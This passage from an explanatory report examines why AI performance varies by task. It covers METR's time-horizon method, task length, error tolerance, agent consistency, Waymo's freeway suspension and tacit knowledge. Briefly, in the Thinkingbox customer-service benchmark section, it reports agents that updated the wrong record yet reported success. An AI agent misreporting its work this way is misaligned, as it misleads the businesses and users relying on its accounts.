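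Clocks also show a limit to that defence. Stanford HAI describes a study in which models trained on 5,000 synthetic clocks improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. A program that draws clocks can label each one with the correct time, whereas a person has to label each photograph. Training on examples that a computer can mark perfectly may therefore not prepare a model for the task people care about.

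We can predict some failures from how models take in text and pictures. *Embers of Autoregression* derived its hypotheses from how models learn, and o1's results confirmed one of them a year later. Anyone who knows how a tokenizer works could predict that inserting a letter would be harder than inserting a word. Dan could sort questions by whether the flat picture misleads before any model had answered them. These forecasts cover which version of a task will go worse, but not when a weakness will disappear, since that depends on training and tools. Simple measures such as the number of tokens have also turned out to be poor guides.

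The explanation also covers only some of AI's strengths and weaknesses. It is relevant to many of the remaining errors on elementary questions, most of which Kelly and colleagues attribute to visual perception. But it does little to explain why AI designs experiments badly, since the relevant facts there are already in plain text. It also doesn't explain most differences between models. In March 2026, the fifteen models in Stanford HAI's chart scored from 8.9% to 50.6% on ClockBench, although they all had to convert the clock images into numbers first.

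## Task length: does AI fail because tasks are long?

Reading a clock takes a person a second or two, but much of the work people would like to hand to AI takes hours or weeks. If AI fails at this work because of its length, AI's success rate should fall as tasks get longer. Researchers can test this because they can measure a task's length independently of AI's performance, by timing a skilled person.

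### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear test of success that a program can apply.
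2. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task.
3. A model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is a logistic one:

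ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human working time and *h* the model's time horizon. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when *t* equals *h*, so *p* is then 50%. Each time the task doubles in length, the log-odds fall by β. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6, so a model with a one-hour horizon should succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Kordi and colleagues used the same kind of curve but estimated difficulty from the models' own results instead of human working time.

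A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, not how long the model works. Agents, which are models that work through tools such as a code editor, are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The professionals start each task without background knowledge of the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

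Estimates have risen quickly:

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | – |

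The intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

METR revised the chart on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with results from a new set of tasks. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that horizons now double every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's level to about 41 hours in fifteen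 months, which agrees with the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

### A constant chance of a fatal mistake

One simple explanation for why success falls with length treats a task as a chain of steps in which a single bad mistake ruins the result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord drew out what this implies for the shape of the curve. Suppose that in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, the chance of a fatal mistake is a small constant λ. The chance of getting through *t* minutes is then (1 − λ) multiplied by itself *t* times, which is very close to

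p = e^(−λt)

If *h* is the length at which the chance is one half, this becomes

p = 2^(−t/h)

and the longest task a model can do with success rate *p* is

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For a model with a 60-minute horizon, this gives

80% success: 60 × log₂(1/0.80) = 60 × 0.322 = 19 minutes

99% success: 60 × log₂(1/0.99) = 60 × 0.0145 = 0.87 minutes, or 52 seconds

METR's logistic curve implies a similar drop. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) uses it to estimate that the best model of early 2025, which had a horizon of about an hour, had a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80% success and under a minute at 99%. No one has measured the 99% figure directly. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors at METR, estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked.

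The two curves differ more on long tasks. For an AI with a one-hour horizon attempting an eight-hour task, Ord's model gives a 0.4% chance of success, while METR's curve with β = 0.6 gives 14%.

GPT-5's results don't fit a single failure rate well. From its 50% success horizon of 137 minutes, Ord's model predicts 80% success at 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). This is weak evidence against a single rate, because METR reads the 80% figure off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figure instead of measuring it separately.

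Repeated attempts provide a better test. If mistakes happen at random and every task of a given length carries the same risk, six attempts at a task with a 50% success rate should all end the same way for only one task in 32. Yet on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts were independent and length alone set the chance of success, about 60% of sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

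At a given length, a model's success depends heavily on the task. A defender of Ord's model could give each task its own failure rate. Averaging over such tasks produces a curve that falls faster at first and more slowly later, roughly as METR's does. But then something other than length has to explain why one two-hour task has a much higher failure rate than another.

A mistake also ruins a task only if nobody corrects it. An agent that writes software can run its program, see an error and fix it. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes that would otherwise have ruined the task, λ falls to a tenth and the horizon becomes ten times as long. Ord's model is therefore compatible with ease of checking as an explanation, since agents should manage longer tasks where they can check their work along the way.

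### How far to trust the sample

Nguyen and Fithian accept that length predicts difficulty well across METR's 228 tasks as a whole, but they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI on average, whatever their length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

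The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human results and used an expert's estimate. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these estimates are more common among the long tasks. Those tasks determine the horizons of the best models. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting them would raise the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were consistently off by as much as two people's times typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

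The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Changing the tasks had a larger effect: when METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. ErnestScribbler also points to a possible bias that only METR has the data to test. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also distort the doubling time.

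A more serious limitation for comparing explanations is that a program could grade almost every task in METR's original set. Kwa points out that companies train their models extensively on such tasks. Because ease of checking varies little across the set, it is good for studying length, but it can't show how length affects work that is hard to check. Length also can't explain why horizons grow, because models get better at two-hour tasks without the tasks getting any shorter.

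### The same length in other kinds of work

In July 2025 METR applied its method to nine benchmarks that had published AI scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take humans. Where it had only a model's overall score, it assumed a β of 0.6, so individual results are rough.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
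| Using a computer's screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Tesla's rate is 0.6 doublings a year. METR calculated it by a different method, so readers can compare Tesla's rate with the others but not its level.

Most of the computer tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, were short, and people took a median of about 112 seconds. Yet by Ho's account, the best model in May 2025 completed little more than 40% of the tasks. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. This looks like the trouble with images that models have when reading clocks. A model that misses the button can fail a two-minute task even if it handles long tasks well.

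Video length was a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that the success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. The extra length might have been irrelevant footage, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the parts of each video that mattered. The length of those parts had little or no effect on accuracy. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as one about a short video.

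On a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also had no significant relationship with what the job paid. This result is harder to explain, because higher-paid jobs presumably take longer and the work resembles METR's own tasks. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know the reason.

The levels in the table are out of date, at least for software, where the horizon has grown from about 100 minutes to about a week. The differences between kinds of work have lasted longer. According to Kwa, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Chess is a much older example. Tamay Besiroglu, cited by Ho, estimated that chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days, though the estimate depends on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to working time.

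Horizons can also differ greatly within one field. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published for real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so the exact ratios may be off. Still, gaps that large suggest that METR's tasks are easier for AI than real work of the same length, perhaps because real work has requirements that no test covers.

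In METR's November tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument seldom takes a week, so weak judgment may explain that result better than task length does.

### What workers say about longer tasks

A much larger study found that length matters far less in ordinary office and professional work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept those for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They had GPT-5 write short, realistic examples of each task. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in no more than 700 words.

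People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person. The study collected 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks, and 60% of the answers were acceptable.

Success fell only slightly with length. The log-odds dropped by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in working time. To compare this with METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling, we need to know how many doublings make a tenfold increase:

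log₂ 10 = 3.32 doublings

0.6 × 3.32 = 2.0 per tenfold increase

A 60% success rate has log-odds of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. Subtracting 2.0 gives −1.59, or a success rate of 17%. Subtracting 0.27 instead gives 0.14, or 53%.

| Source of the slope | Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase | Success at 10 times the length | Success at 100 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's typical model | 2.0 | 17% | 3% |
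| METR's data, re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 1.08 | 34% | 15% |
| Workers' ratings | 0.27 | 53% | 47% |

All three rows start from 60% success. The middle row is probably the fairer comparison with the workers' ratings. METR fits a separate curve for each model, whereas Mertens and colleagues pool all the models for their main result, which can flatten the slope because strong and weak models fail at different lengths. But most of the curves they fitted to single models were about as flat as the pooled one, so pooling doesn't explain the whole difference. Even the smaller of METR's two slopes is four times steeper than theirs.

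The paper's title refers to what these slopes would mean for workers. If the curve is steep, a better model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, like a crashing wave. If it is flat, success rises gradually at every length, like a tide. In the workers' ratings, newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

A flat curve also makes time horizons misleading. With a slope of 0.27, raising success from 60% to 70% makes the horizon about 43 times as long, because even a very long task is only slightly harder than a short one. With METR's usual slope, the same gain lengthens the horizon by about two-thirds. Mertens and colleagues calculate that horizons doubled every 2.7 months in their data, faster than in METR's data, but they prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

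### Why the two slopes differ

Scoring is an obvious difference. METR's programs mark a solution right or wrong, and one error in a long piece of software can make the whole thing fail. A person reading 700 words may accept a minor flaw or miss an error. But automatic tests aren't always stricter. In other work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their software as a whole than when a program scored it.

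The format may also have made long tasks easier, because the examples had to contain all the information needed for the answer. If a worker says that a report takes 20 hours, the worker may spend some of that time finding facts that the example already supplied, in which case the model does only part of the job. Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit could have had the opposite effect by making answers to long tasks worse, though 84% of the answers were under 600 words.

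Mertens and colleagues put more weight on the nature of the tasks. They show that a logistic curve can arise if a task of length *T* contains

N = N₀ × T^γ

critical steps that depend on one another, where γ sets how fast these steps multiply as tasks get longer. The larger γ is, the steeper the slope. In debugging, each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only in the light of earlier ones, so nearly all the steps depend on one another. A long report may instead consist of many separate parts, and a weak paragraph in one doesn't spoil the rest. METR deliberately excludes work that splits up easily. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

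This explanation is reasonable, but nobody counted the dependent steps in either set of tasks, so γ is inferred from the slope it is meant to explain. Researchers could test the explanation by having people map which steps depend on which before any model attempts the tasks.

Task selection probably contributes as well. Kwa says that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, while Mertens and colleagues began by removing tasks that looked unsuitable for AI. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks, which take a few seconds and at which models almost always succeed, only reduced its slope from 1.08 to 0.99, so those tasks are not the reason the slope is steep.

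Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve by mixing up short and long tasks. But to explain the whole difference, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible.

### Between fields and within them

The workers' ratings cover 22 groups of occupations, so they also show whether fields with longer tasks are harder for AI. Eight of them illustrate the range:

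| Occupations | Average task length | Acceptable answers | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 5.1 h | 69.0% | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Construction and extraction | 12.1 h | 68.4% | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Healthcare support | 1.3 h | 68.0% | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Personal care and service | 2.9 h | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 h | 63.9% | −0.14 |
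| Computing and mathematics | 20.2 h | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 h | 55.1% | −0.34 |
| Legal | 10.1 h | 49.8% | 0.07 (not significant) |

The repair and construction tasks are the written parts of those jobs, because the study left out purely physical work. Longer tasks were significantly harder for AI in about half of the groups, and the study found no clear relationship in the rest.

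Groups with longer tasks tend to have lower success. Across all 22 groups, the correlation between success and the logarithm of average task length is about −0.7, and success falls by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in average length. But when Mertens and colleagues controlled for occupation and other differences, a tenfold increase lowered success by only about 4 to 6 points. The fields with long tasks, such as engineering and management, are therefore probably harder for other reasons too.

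AI's success rate was 8.3 points lower in computing than in office support. The average computing task is about six times as long, which might account for about 5 of those points, based on the study's overall relationship between task length and success. But AI's success rate was almost 19 points higher on construction tasks than on legal tasks, even though construction tasks are slightly longer on average. Length can't explain that gap, which may exist because lawyers are stricter raters.

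Length explains even less of the differences between METR's kinds of task. The horizon for using a computer is 40 to 100 times shorter than the horizon for software, so models do much worse at computer use even when the tasks take people equally long. Something else must cause that difference, such as how well models read a screen. Within software, where one mistake can spoil the later steps, length is a useful predictor, except for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

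## How much error a task allows

A model that is right 95% of the time could be useful for drafting emails but disastrous for running payroll. A bad draft wastes a few seconds of the user's time, while a wrong payment can take weeks to put right. AI can therefore look strong at one task and weak at another even when it succeeds equally often at both, because the tasks differ in error tolerance, which is how often a system can fail at a task before it is no longer worth using.

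### The break-even success rate

Suppose that someone uses an AI's answers without checking them. A success is worth *V*, a failure costs *L*, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. The average value of each use is

pV − (1 − p)L

which is above zero when

p > L / (V + L)

If the loss from a failure (*L*) is nine times the value of a success (*V*), the AI must succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth using. If the loss is 999 times the value, it must succeed more than 99.9% of the time. A new model that raises the success rate from 89% to 91% at both tasks would therefore be worth using for the first but not the second.

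| Cost of a failure | Break-even rate | Average value per use at 89% | Average value per use at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9V | 90% | −0.10V | +0.10V |
| 999V | 99.9% | −109V | −89V |

The new model is worth using for the first task but is still far from good enough for the second. Anyone who judged AI by the jobs it had taken over would see a breakthrough in the first task and no progress in the second.

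Ho thinks real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more, but isn't sure what the right figure is in general. Requiring at least 95% corresponds to a failure doing at least 19 times as much harm as a success does good. By Ho's method, a model with a one-hour time horizon could handle tasks of only about three minutes with a 95% success rate.

The break-even formula compares using AI with leaving the job undone. If a person would otherwise do it, with success rate *q* and wage *w*, and the AI itself costs almost nothing, AI is the better choice when

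p > q − w / (V + L)

Suppose a person succeeds at a task 99.99% of the time and earns half the value of a success. If a failure costs as much as a success is worth, AI can replace this person at a success rate of 75%. If a failure costs 999 times as much, AI needs a success rate of 99.94%. As failures become more costly, the saved wage matters less and AI has to come closer to human reliability.

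### Checking in use and checking in training

Users can avoid most of this problem if they can check answers cheaply. Suppose that a check costs *c* and catches every failure before it does harm. Each use is then worth *pV* − *c* on average, so AI is worth using when

p > c / V

If checking costs a tenth of what a success is worth, a success rate just above 10% is enough, however much an undetected failure would cost. Real checks miss things, though. If the check lets through a share *m* of the failures, the threshold becomes

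p > (c + mL) / (V + mL)

If a check misses one failure in a hundred, the AI needs a success rate of about 17% when a failure causes a loss of 9*V*, and 92% when the loss is 999*V*.

This helps explain why AI spread early among programmers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

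Wei's law is about checks during training, which change the model. A user's check of an answer doesn't change the model and only stops one bad answer from doing harm. This kind of check can still work when it is slow and depends on personal taste, but the user seldom has an answer key.

Some tasks are easy to check in only one of these ways. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card can tell at a glance whether it will do, but people's tastes differ, so a program can't score such pictures reliably. Customer service is often the reverse. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a set of simulated businesses in which agents issue refunds, change bookings and update insurance claims. The designers know what each database should contain at the end, so a program can mark every attempt. Training the open model Qwen3.8-27B with these marks raised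 its average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%.

A real business doesn't have a correct final database to compare the agent's result with. Many failed attempts in Thinkingbox also looked normal, because the agent made valid changes and ended the conversation properly. In some, it had updated the wrong record and reported success.

### Right on average or right every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an AI fails at random or always at the same tasks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* gives the example of an agent that succeeds at 70% of attempts to rebook a flight. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calculates its chances over three attempts:

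at least one success: 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

three successes: 0.7³ = 34.3%

This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Another agent might always succeed with 70% of bookings and always fail with the rest. Its average would be the same, but both of the figures above would be 70%. The second agent is much more useful if the company can recognise the difficult bookings and give them to people.

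Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times. If *pᵢ* is the success rate on task *i*, outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2pᵢ − 1)²

The first agent scores 0.16 and the second scores 1.

Li, Ko and colleagues ran each of 507 Thinkingbox tasks 20 times. Four of their 18 models show how much consistency can vary:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts |
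|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. Kimi-K3 solved 17.6% of the tasks consistently and 76.3% inconsistently, and never solved the other 6.1%. GPT-6 Astra has almost the same average, but it consistently solved more than two and a half times as many tasks as Kimi-K3. A business that compared only the averages would miss most of the difference between the two models.

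Coding agents are inconsistent too. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), their scores typically fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, but all three times on only 31%. It never succeeded on any task in another group of 18, so there it lacked the ability, not just consistency.

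Reinforcement learning can use a model's occasional successes to improve it. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the share of tasks a model solves at least once does not predict or limit how well it will do after training.

To look for progress over time, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changes such as rewording, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. The score rose only slightly over the two years, even though accuracy improved a great deal. Reliability gains were moderate on the customer-service tasks and close to zero on the general ones.

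The consistency part of that score can make progress look worse than it is. An agent that always fails a task scores a perfect 1 for consistency on it, and one that learns to succeed half the time drops to 0. Some of the apparent stagnation may therefore come from models that now sometimes solve tasks they used to fail every time. The confidence results are easier to interpret. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than before, but on the general tasks they got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If they could, people would need to check only the doubtful answers.

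### Why driverless cars took so long

Driving allows little error, and a passenger has no time to check each decision. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, discussed why self-driving cars have taken so long with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy dates the first demonstrations to the 1980s and remembers a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public only in 2020.

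Karpathy attributes the delay to a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. Karpathy thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in five years. The number of nines a task needs for unchecked use follows from the break-even formula:

nines = log₁₀(1 + L/V)

This gives one nine when a failure loses 9*V* and three when it loses 999*V*. If Karpathy is right, reaching three nines takes three times as much total work as reaching one, even if AI improves at the same speed on both tasks. Rabanser and colleagues cite a much stricter US target for aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or nine nines per hour.

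The rule is one engineer's estimate, and Karpathy was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained. Patel objected that much of the time had gone into basic perception and common sense, which newer models already bring to other jobs. His objection is close to the explanation from Moravec's paradox. If he is right, other kinds of work need not take as long as driving. Karpathy doubted that models get these abilities without any extra work. One perfect ride in 2014 can't settle their disagreement, because it may not have included any of the rare situations that are hardest to perceive.

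Human drivers set a high standard, too. Waymo reports that in the cities where it operates, they are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one in about 265,000 miles. This means they drive more than 99.999% of miles without an injury crash. Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

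Waymo raised the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of such crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, supports the result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, in which Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report, though only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

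### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes what led to the order. On 5 November three cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city that had them, for the second time in 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that later that month the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

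According to Waymo, the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The order can be reasonable despite the company's good safety record, because the human crash rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways. The cars were also repeating a known mistake. Waymo had reported more than a dozen drives into closed freeway work zones in June, and its corrections had not stopped them. Cars that run the same software are likely to fail in the same situations, which an average over millions of miles doesn't show. They resemble the agent that always fails with the same bookings, and the remedy was similar. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, but stay off freeways unless a specialist is at the wheel.

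Public expectations may raise the threshold further. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. One order of magnitude safer means 90% fewer crashes, and two orders means 99% fewer. Waymo's reported reduction reaches 90% for serious crashes but not for all injury crashes. If a company can lose its permit over one widely shared video, then *L* includes much more than the damage on the road, and AI needs a higher success rate than a human driver doing the same job.

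People can check some of a self-driving car's decisions while it is in use. Reimer notes that remote staff can help when a car runs into difficulty. Karpathy suspects that people are more involved than passengers realise, but he has no inside knowledge of Waymo.

### Ability or adoption?

Image generation has far lower stakes than driving. At the 34% success rate in Cazzaniga's clock test, a user needs about three tries on average to get a correct picture, and can spot and discard the wrong ones at a glance. An image generator can therefore be popular with a success rate that would make a self-driving car unusable.

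However, error tolerance doesn't explain why the generators get clocks wrong. *V*, *L* and *c* describe the job and the people who depend on it, and changing them doesn't change the model's success rate. When a benchmark marks every answer right or wrong by the same rule, differences in the scores must come from something else. Error tolerance mainly predicts where people will use AI and how capable they will think it is. California's order didn't change how well Waymo's cars could drive, although the work-zone incidents also revealed a real weakness.

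The same distinction applies within software. Karpathy contrasts "vibe coding", in which people let AI write a program with little concern for its details, with code for systems that hold millions of people's personal data. A model may write both equally well, but a mistake in the second kind could expose all that data.

Tolerance for error might still affect ability indirectly. A developer can let a model produce thousands of failed drawings, but can't let it crash thousands of cars on public roads. Companies can also start using AI earlier for tasks that tolerate errors. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, this use produces data that improves the AI further. Nobody has measured how large these effects are.

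The explanation predicts that, among tasks at which AI succeeds equally often, people will first let it work alone where *L*/*V* is small, and first use it with supervision where *c*/*V* is small. Researchers would have to estimate these costs in advance, for example from insurance claims and the wages of the people who check the work.

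## Tacit knowledge and missing context

People who check an AI's work sometimes reject it for breaking a rule that nobody wrote down. An editor may know that a report has the wrong tone for a client without being able to say why. If the tacit-knowledge explanation is right, AI should be weakest where work depends on such unwritten know-how, because models learn mainly from written records.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was driving, which nobody learns by studying the theory of the motor car. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) uses this observation to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers had to spell out every step of a conventional program, so they could automate only work whose steps someone could state. Bookkeeping follows stated rules, but persuading a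 client or cleaning a cluttered room doesn't. Computers therefore replaced many middle-wage office and factory jobs, while demand grew for both professionals and low-wage service workers.

Machine learning seemed to offer a way around the problem. A program can learn to recognise chairs from thousands of labelled photographs by adjusting itself until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to define a chair. Autor described this as computer science's attempt to overcome the paradox, but in 2014 he still thought it would be immensely difficult to replace people in tasks that need adaptability, common sense and creativity.

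### Three kinds of missing knowledge

People often use "tacit knowledge" for three different problems, each with its own remedy:

| What is missing | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skill that people can't put into words | Hearing that a remark is sarcastic | Training on many examples, or practice with feedback |
| Know-how that nobody has written down | Why a laboratory dropped one experiment and tried another | Recording people at work, or asking experts to write a guide |
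| Context that the model did not receive | An email in which the client changed the deadline | Giving the model documents, messages or a memory |

Missing context and tacit knowledge need different remedies. Training a model on more of other people's emails will not teach it a particular client's deadline, and a longer guide to sarcasm may not help anyone recognize it.

In principle, researchers could separate the three by applying the remedies one at a time. Suppose that a model succeeds at 40% of a company's tasks with only the instructions, 60% once it also has the relevant documents and messages, 70% with a guide written by experienced staff, and 75% after training on examples of their work. The gains are then

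missing context: 60 − 40 = 20 points

unrecorded know-how: 70 − 60 = 10 points

skill that people can't express: 75 − 70 = 5 points

The remaining 25% of failures have some other cause or need more examples than the company has. The last gain is the least certain, because examples can also teach rules that the experts forgot to put in the guide.

### An assistant that learned from the best agents

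The best-known evidence that AI can pick up tacit knowledge comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. It was trained on data from past chats, including their outcomes and whether the company's best agents had handled them.

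Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most experienced and most skilled worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits without anyone having to write down what made those agents good. After the assistant was introduced, the weaker agents' messages became more like those of the stronger ones. Agents who had used it also kept part of their gains when the software went down, so they seem to have learned something from it.

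However, support chats are an unusually favourable case. The whole job takes place in text, and the company had kept the text and knew which chats had ended well, whereas a repair technician's best habits leave no such record. The study also measured people working with AI at one company, so it doesn't show how the assistant would have done alone. The similarity in wording only suggests that the assistant spread expertise, because giving everyone the same phrases would make their messages more alike even if the phrases carried no expertise.

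### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Software projects have standards that automatic tests don't cover. Maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review of the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. It passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was acceptable as it stood.

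| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Repairing the four attempts that passed would have taken an estimated 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original work took.

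Little of this failure is clearly due to tacit knowledge. METR chose projects whose developers discuss everything in public, and its staff checked that the tasks needed no private information, so the model did not fail for lack of it. Both projects are also well documented. The model even broke formatting rules, which are very explicit and which a program can usually check in seconds. Readability is a better example of an unwritten standard, but only two of the four passing attempts had readability faults.

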